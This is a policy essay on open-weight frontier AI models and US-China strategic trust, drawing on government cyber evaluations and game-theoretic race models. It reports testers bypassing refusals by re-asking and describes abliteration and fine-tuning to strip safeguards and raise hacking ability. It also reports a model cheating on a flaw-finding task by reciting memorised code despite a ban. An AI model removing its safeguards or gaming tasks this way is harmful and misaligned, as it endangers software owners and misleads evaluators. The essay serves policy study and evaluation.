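# Open release of frontier AI models and strategic trust between the United States and China

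## What are open-weight frontier models, and who publishes them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers, often more than a trillion, that the model learns in training and that determine its output. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. The armed forces of both countries also use AI, and each government keeps part of that work secret. It is unclear whether open publication makes Washington and Beijing more confident about each other or leaves their military programmes as hidden as before. The answer depends partly on what a developer reveals when it publishes a model.

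Most of the models at issue are frontier models, meaning their general capability is at or near the highest any model has reached. A model at the frontier in January can be well behind it by autumn.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders use the model through an app or a programming interface. They can question it and study its answers, but they cannot copy or inspect the weights. The developer can monitor use, ban users, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model.

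An open-weight model is one that anyone can "download, run, and modify", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private machines without sending data to the developer. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. They can also examine its internal calculations, as some safety research requires, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

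News reports often confuse open weights with open source. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can study and repeat the developer's work. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, meet that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

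Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, is typical. Its weights are free for commercial use, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can test and modify the model, but they have to guess how it was trained and on what data.

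Lambert sorts licences into permissive ones, which let people use, change and resell a model freely, and custom ones, which attach conditions. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen use permissive terms. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from firms that earn more than $20 million by serving the model to others, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Courts have yet to test much of this, and a foreign defence ministry would have little reason to worry about licence terms.

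### Publication is permanent, and running the model is expensive

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can keep it on a private machine and pass it on, and the developer cannot monitor or switch off any of the copies. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The safeguards released with the weights are weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

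Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so they have started taking precautions before release. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Before releasing them, it also measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Maier adds that nobody outside the company could check its reported scores until it released the weights.

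Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people can run them at home. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. The software directory TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists the file sizes as 2.22 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or two bytes per weight, and 626 gigabytes in a compressed version. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Designers reduce calculation by dividing the model into "experts" and using only a few for each fragment of text, so Ergo uses 55 billion weights at a time. The machine still needs fast access to all the weights, which for the biggest models usually requires a server with several specialised chips.

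The hardware needed to run an open-weight frontier model is too expensive for hobbyists but not for governments, and this barrier falls with time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model of 816 billion weights that runs on high-end Apple desktop computers. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less, a result listed on its *Open-weight models*. Renting capacity can also be cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed Claude models in its comparison.

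### Who publishes at the end of 2026

American companies were the first to release open-weight models at scale. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 and the much larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chinese developers then became the main publishers. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai followed during 2025. All four 2026 entries in Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs to August of that year, are Chinese.

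The main Chinese publishers are:

- DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro was one of the two open models that AISI tested in July 2026 as candidates for the lead in cyber capability.
- Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes many sizes under a permissive licence.
- Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in early December 2026.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which released GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026.

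However, not all Chinese models are open. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offers some of its strongest Qwen models only through its own cloud service.

Among American companies, Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models (gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and the Gemma family) but offer their best, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, only as services. Meta also holds back its best model. It published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, shortly after launching the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Amazon's first open-weight language model, Ergo, overtook Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model within seven weeks. Ergo may not be the easiest to adopt, since Amazon optimised it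 for its own chips (Slashdot, 2026, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, citing TechCrunch).

In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. Publishing one model while keeping a better one closed is ordinary commercial practice for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the days or months between the two releases.

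*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general capability, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368.

Two other groups looked only at cybersecurity, which has the most direct military use of the abilities that outsiders regularly measure. For Epoch AI, Barry worked with Jaeho Lee on an index that combines many hacking and security tests, described in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

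AISI ran its own tests, giving models 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively better on the short tasks than on the long attacks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

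| Measurement | Subject | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American open model | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
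| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Much of the spread comes from which skills are tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out in July 2026. But in a joint cyber test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Part of that test required models to build a complete exploit from a known flaw (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Results also vary between cybersecurity tasks. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and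 GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but lost to both at exploiting them.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test is public. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, when its questions get into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo and its competitors show an extreme form of the same contrast. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's unpublished test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Fable 72.6. The two tests also involve different tasks, so contamination probably explains only part of this contrast. Still, Amazon was promoting an open model and had no obvious motive to favour closed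 ones.

An open model's lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Barry's October figure predates those weights. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed similarly on three new simulated networks to a closed model released in June. The two models were released about five months apart, and AISI concludes that its earlier estimate "has broadly held".

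Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for general capability on public tests, and it is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI calculated for the first part of 2026 using a different index. Six months is a safer estimate for hacking and for long tasks that developers have not seen in advance.

These numbers all come from comparisons between public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and no index covers any model a military has built or altered for itself. People who agree on the measurements can therefore still draw opposite conclusions about how publishing models affects relations between the two countries.

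Some argue that publishing models lets rivals see each other's capability. An American agency can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it for as long as it likes, so it doesn't have to base its plans on guesses about what the Chinese model can do. That would ease the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other. Beijing learns less about American capability, because the best American models can't be downloaded.

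The opposing claim is that publication shows only what a state is willing to show. Moonshot reduced its model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights, and Meta published its second-best system. If companies choose what to reveal for ordinary commercial and safety reasons, a government with a military secret has stronger reasons to do so, and a published model may reveal very little about what the government withholds.

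## When does information about a rival's strength build trust?

Evidence of what Chinese developers can build could calm or alarm American officials, depending on what they expect Beijing to do with that ability. Political scientists first studied this problem for battleships and missiles, and researchers have since built formal models of it for AI races.

### The security dilemma

Governments can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that this happens because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

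Jervis compares states to hunters in a story by Rousseau. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, yet each will stay only if he expects the rest to. Governments have another reason to doubt each other, since leaders can't bind their successors and a state that is content today may not be in ten years.

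In Jervis's account, how severe the security dilemma is depends on two things. The first is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to hold one's own. If it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attack, arms races are likely. If striking first gives an advantage, crises turn into wars. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When they can, peaceful states recognise each other by the weapons they buy, and they get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. They can also agree to ban weapons mainly useful for attack.

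| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for warnings | Doubly stable |

Jervis places most of history in the top right box and Europe before 1914 close to the top left. Europe's leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. Governments' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as its actual effects.

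### Offence and defence in general-purpose models

Few weapons could be harder to classify as offensive or defensive than a general-purpose AI model. The same weights can summarise invoices, find a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it, or find that flaw for an intruder. Jervis looks for physical clues, such as a fort being unable to move and so unable to occupy anyone's land, but a file of weights has no such limits. Even when a developer suppresses a skill, as Moonshot did with exploit-writing, a cautious defence ministry would assume that fine-tuning might restore it.

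One of Jervis's nuclear examples suggests that the equipment around a weapon can be better evidence of a state's intentions than the weapon itself. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were no use for finding other submarines. A state that wanted to threaten its rival's submarines needed separate anti-submarine equipment, so it could show restraint by not building any. For AI, the equivalent is whatever a military adds to a general model, such as data from weapons trials, links to sensors and targeting systems, or access to an adversary's networks. These additions reveal much more about purpose than the base model does, but armed forces have little reason to publish them.

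It is harder to say whether AI favours offence or defence. In cybersecurity, a defender can run a new model on its own software and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. But the fixes have to reach every machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. A published model also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Jervis had a similar difficulty with conventional weapons. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of the defence, but later studies cast doubt on this, and he declined to give a verdict.

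This puts the United States and China in the top row of Jervis's table, but it is unclear which column they are in. If either government concludes, rightly or wrongly, that AI favours whoever attacks first, it will have reason to behave like the powers of 1914.

### Trust as a probability

In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd analyzes the dilemma in terms of trust, which he defines as a state's estimate of the probability that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Each state in his model knows its own aims but has to guess the other's (Yoder and Haynes, 2020, *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*).

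A small game shows how this works. Two states each choose between restraint and arming, and the numbers show how much a peaceful state values each outcome:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy and will show restraint. Restraint earns 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing if the rival arms, so its average payoff is 4p. Arming earns 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 if the rival arms, so its average payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4p ≥ p + 2, that is, when p is at least two thirds.

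For a government that is 60 per cent sure of its rival, arming therefore has a higher expected payoff than restraint (2.6 against 2.4), so it will arm even though it likes mutual restraint best. Two peaceful states that are each 60 per cent sure of the other will both arm and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

The two-thirds figure depends on these payoffs. If being caught unarmed is worth 1 instead of 0, because the state can recover, the threshold falls to one half. If it is worth −4, the threshold rises to six sevenths, or about 86 per cent. Jervis likewise argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American debate about the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected such a lead to be catastrophic.

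Evidence about a rival's intentions therefore changes p, while evidence about its capability changes the payoffs, especially how much a government loses if it shows restraint and the rival arms. The payoffs in turn determine how much trust a cautious government requires. An American official who discovers that Chinese models are better than expected may decide that restraint has become too risky without thinking any worse of Beijing's intentions.

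### Signals that a hostile state would not copy

To raise p, a state has to do something that a hostile state would be less likely to do than a trustworthy one. Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at 25 per cent. If trustworthy and hostile governments are equally likely to allow the publication of strong models, publication leaves that estimate unchanged. To raise it to two thirds, a trustworthy government would have to be six times as likely as a hostile one to allow publication.

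Political scientists call an act that separates the two a costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing at home to break. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He finds it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

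The leaders Fearon describes are trying to show that they will keep to a threat or commitment. But spending a lot of money won't necessarily help a state look peaceful, since a hostile state may be just as willing to spend it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that a state can reassure others by taking risks for the sake of mutual cooperation, if trustworthy states will take bigger risks than untrustworthy ones will.

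Adding a preliminary round to the game shows why the size of the gamble matters. An expansionist state has the same payoffs as a peaceful one, except that it gets 4 for arming against a restrained rival and 3 for mutual restraint. In a single round it always arms. Suppose again that each side thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is peaceful. The states first play a round for smaller stakes, and a peaceful state shows restraint in the main round only if both sides did so in the first. The table gives the total payoff each type can expect from its first move.

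| First-round stakes as a share of the main stakes | Peaceful state: restraint / arming | Expansionist state: restraint / arming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.60 / 2.23 | 2.58 / 2.25 | Both prefer restraint, so it proves nothing |
| One third | 2.83 / 2.75 | 2.75 / 2.83 | Only the peaceful state shows restraint |
| Equal | 3.50 / 4.25 | 3.25 / 4.50 | Neither dares |

If the first-round stakes are very low, the expansionist state will cooperate so that it can cheat later, and if they are high, even the peaceful state will be too afraid to go first. At 25 per cent trust, the signal works only when the first-round stakes are between about 29 and 40 per cent of the main ones. At 10 per cent trust, that range narrows to between 10.5 and 11.8 per cent. Some workable range always remains, and Kydd reaches the same conclusion in his own model, where two peaceful states can always find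 a signal that works, however little they trust each other at first. But real governments can't measure the stakes this precisely and would probably miss such a narrow range.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Their subjects cooperated best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but much less often than it predicts, and even the most credible signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also did more damage than the model predicts. Laboratory subjects aren't governments, but they had clear rules and known payoffs, which Washington and Beijing lack, so I expect reassurance between the two governments to be harder than Kydd's theory implies.

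### What weights show about capability and intent

Published weights are mainly evidence of capability. Anyone can measure how well a model writes code or finds software flaws, but the weights don't show what a government plans to do with those skills. They do give some evidence of intent, such as which requests the model refuses and which abilities its developer chose to weaken. But a company makes those choices, and its government may have different plans.

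Even as evidence of capability, a published model establishes only the minimum that a country can build. A Chinese release could reassure an American analyst who had feared something stronger, but only if the analyst believed that Chinese developers publish close to their best work and that the PLA has nothing better.

Publication has a similar weakness as a signal of goodwill. The developer loses revenue and control and may help rivals, but a government that keeps a stronger military model in reserve loses little by letting a company publish a weaker one. A hostile state could therefore do the same. Evidence would be needed to show whether American officials have nevertheless taken Chinese releases as goodwill.

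Jervis has more faith in inspection. When each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of danger, even though either side could still change its mind later. But inspectors may learn things that would help their own side attack, so states are reluctant to admit them. Jervis also recommends breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's behaviour before risking more. A run of open releases looks a bit like such a series, but it isn't an exchange, since Chinese developers publish whether or not the best American models stay closed.

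### Models in which information raises the danger

So far, information about capability has looked merely insufficient. Two formal models suggest that it can do harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

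The authors solve the game for three states of knowledge. With two teams, the safety levels (never above 1) are:

- μ/2e if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own
- x/(1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, x
- the leader's lead divided by e if everyone knows everything

Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows both |
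|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the middle two rows, the teams are safer when they can't see each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will also take big risks if it sees a strong rival close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. In the last row, by contrast, there is less enmity and a narrower range of capability, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

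*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes a strong assumption in this model, that the team with the higher score always wins. In the paper's version, two states compete and the outcome depends partly on luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves that chance. When m is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and when m is very high, even the smallest lead decides the race.

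In the model, information has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap take fewer risks, because the laggard can't catch up by cutting corners, while states that discover a narrow gap sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above it. The lower the decisiveness, the less a state gains by cutting corners. At 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of the maximum safety effort.

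The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit their argument less neatly. They use the missile race of the late 1950s to show the danger of secrecy, and argue that credible disclosure might have prevented it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and Moscow had 4. Ignorance may explain how the race started, but it does not explain most of the build-up, which came after 1961 and gave the United States more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

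Sputnik is their example of the opposite danger, that accurate public information can start a race between close rivals. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone how far the Soviets had got. He then made it a priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

### How well the models fit the United States and China

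Both models are most worrying when rivals are close, and by some measures the United States and China are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Other measures show a wider gap. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American systems in the joint AISI and CAISI cyber test. Published weights can therefore reveal a close race in one skill and a comfortable lead in another, and neither model predicts which one a government will react to.

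A wide gap doesn't always reduce the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival won't use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. American and Chinese leaders would presumably both prefer a rival's success to a global disaster, which puts enmity below 1, but nobody knows by how much.

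Decisiveness is just as uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high when developers are improving an existing technology. In 2023 they treated language models as a case of hype, citing experts who thought that human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster than those experts expected, so governments have more reason to think that extra effort will make a difference. But Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months. If so, the contest may have no end point, and a model with one winner and one prize describes it poorly.

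The basic models are probably too optimistic because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas both the United States and China are already deploying powerful systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk as well, both sides invest less in safety and the danger rises. They also suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do, but they infer this from research on military casualties, which is weak evidence about Chinese AI policy.

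Both models differ most from reality in how they treat information. They assume that everyone's capability is either hidden or known, and neither lets a state choose what to reveal. In reality, companies and governments on both sides make that choice. Publication also hands over the capability itself, so it can change the gap it reveals, a problem Bostrom has analysed separately.

These models measure the risk of an accident with hostility held fixed, so they don't show that openness reduces trust. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of their model, so openness that made the two governments less hostile could be worth having even if it also made the race look closer.

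Sharing might do more good as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks its promise. A developer that has already published its weights has no such leverage, because its rival keeps the model even if it breaks a promise.

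## What can a rival learn from published weights?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 by downloading its weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and running them on its own cloud servers. It sent no questions to Z.ai. A Chinese government laboratory could do the same with Amazon's Ergo. A state with a rival's weights can also remove the model's safeguards, train it further, study its internal calculations and check it against an agreed standard. Some of this work costs a few hundred dollars and gives results that others can repeat, while some is still closer to research than to inspection.

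### Testing a model without telling its developer

An agency that questions a model through the developer's service leaves a record of its questions, which may reveal the agency's concerns. A downloaded copy involves "no usage logging", as SecureWorld's *Alert* points out, so the developer can't recognise a tester and quietly switch to a better-behaved model.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a version of the model compressed to 8-bit numbers because Z.ai seems to use that version in its own service. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran nine capability tests in hacking, programming, science and mathematics. In the longer tasks, the model could run commands, read the results and try again up to a fixed limit, such as 300 messages for each exploit.

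Testing a rival's published model is cheap by government standards. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), puts the estimated usage fees at $679 and the running time at about 74 hours. An agency that wants to keep its testing secret has to pay for its own server instead, which costs more.

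Getting a meaningful score is harder than paying for the test. On the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below its predecessor's 2.80. The logs showed that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote in those tasks earned no points. The institute changed three settings, two of which controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. An agency that relied on the first score could have wrongly reported that Chinese hacking capability was falling.

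| Tester | GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first attempt | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | 54.4% |
| CAISI, best of three tries at each task | About 61% |

The scores in the last three rows are close, given that CAISI allowed more tries. Competent testers in rival countries can therefore roughly agree on how well a published model scores.

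The two countries may still disagree about what a model's test score means. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them and then reviewed how it did so. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. The model repeatedly recited code from memory even when Irregular explicitly banned it. Cutting off the internet doesn't solve this, because the remembered code is in the weights. A defence ministry wants to know how well the model would find flaws in the ministry's own unpublished software, and a score on famous public code could be a poor guide to that.

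### What the government evaluations found

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its first results appeared in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It published evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May (CAISI, 2026). In July, it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI.

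| Chinese model | American comparison models | Capability tests | Selected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 13 of 19 benchmarks | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and programming tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 benchmarks | Cybench (hacking): 40.0, against 73.5 for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | PortBench (programming): 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
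| GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 benchmarks | ExploitBench: 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models | ExploitBench and a simulated company network | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 exploit tasks, against an average of 20 |

CAISI combines such results with a method that examiners developed for testing students. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)). CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

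The V4 Pro evaluation is the best argument for independent testing. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which committed to its tests before seeing any results, estimated the lag at eight months. V4 Pro and an American model both scored 96 per cent on one public mathematics contest, but their scores differed widely on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

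The Kimi K3 result is less certain. NIST published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the testers had to use a hosted copy and could run only some of their tests. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent. The closed American models also ran with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

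Beijing has some reason to distrust CAISI. When CAISI released its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and described the work as a comparison with "adversary AI". But CAISI also publishes results that are favorable to Chinese developers, which it probably would not do if it only wanted propaganda. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, and none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent.

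Outsiders have so far learned less from Chinese evaluations. In 2025 a leading government-affiliated think tank tested 15 open Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks, according to an essay in The Wire China, which gives no scores. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Venustech. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is evidence that the model is capable, but the developer took part in the testing, and a count of flaws is hard to compare with other results. Some of the flaws were in Windows, macOS and Android, so the exercise may reassure American officials less than Z.ai intended.

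### Removing safeguards and looking for the ceiling

All these scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. CAISI, for instance, left the models' trained refusals in place throughout its GLM-5.2 assessment. A defence ministry that wanted to know the most a rival's model could do would need further tests, such as running the model with its refusals removed.

The ministry would start by removing the model's refusals. A technique called abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it from the weights. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. The ministry would then fine-tune the model on examples of the skill it wants, connect it to specialised tools and give it more time and more attempts. Researchers have pushed open models towards harmful biological and cyber uses on limited computing budgets,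 so money is unlikely to stop a state.

For hacking, the first step might change little. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. Tools probably matter more. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who argues that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and act by itself. The Japanese institute raised the score more than thirteenfold by correcting the harness settings, without changing the weights.

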